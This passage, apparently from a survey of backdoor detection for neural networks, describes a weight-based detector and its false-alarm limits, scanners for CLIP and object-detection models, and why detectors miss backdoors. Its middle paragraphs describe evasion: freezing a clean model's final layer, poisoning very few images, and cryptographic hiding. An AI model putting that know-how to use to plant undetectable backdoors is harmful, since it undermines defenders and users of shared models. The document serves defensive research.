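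(w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > w_j · f(x) − w_t · f(x)

Suppose the right-hand side is 6 and the trigger raises a single feature by 2. If the biases are equal, the target class's weight for that feature must exceed the other class's by more than 3. Training on triggered images therefore tends to leave unusual weights or an unusual bias for the target class, and the detector checks for these.

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger and 12 network designs, including vision transformers. It found 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about one millisecond per model. Other detectors that need no data found less than 65% on the same benchmark.

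The speed makes it practical to scan every model on a sharing platform. As with NEO, though, most alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, there would be about ten false alarms for each correct one. An attacker could also try to evade this test by freezing the final layer of a clean model and training only the earlier layers, so that the trigger produces features resembling the target class's ordinary ones.

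Two other detectors differ in the access they need. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a trigger for each class of a CLIP model that a service provider has adapted to a customer's task. It needs the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside that task. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) works without the weights, using an object detector's predictions before the step that discards overlapping boxes, a few clean images, and the frequency of each class in the training data. Its setting is closest to that of the one-pixel signature, where the user can only submit images and read the outputs.

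*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) gives two reasons why detectors still miss backdoors. If the attacker alters very few training images, the backdoor may work but leave only a weak trace. Also, some ordinary classes have such strong features that they stand out as much as the target class does. Both problems apply to signatures too, since one class's map could have a high peak because of a trigger or because a single bright pixel happens to suggest that digit.

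As of late 2026, scanners can detect many familiar backdoors, particularly when the user has the weights or a set of similar labelled models. No scanner can certify that an arbitrary model is clean, and Reese and colleagues note that detection is especially hard in theory if the attacker hides the backdoor with cryptographic methods. A positive result is easier to confirm than a negative one. The user can reconstruct a candidate trigger for the suspected class and paste it into clean images of other classes. If the model then assigns nearly all of them to the suspected class, it has a serious weakness, whether an attacker planted it or training produced it by accident.
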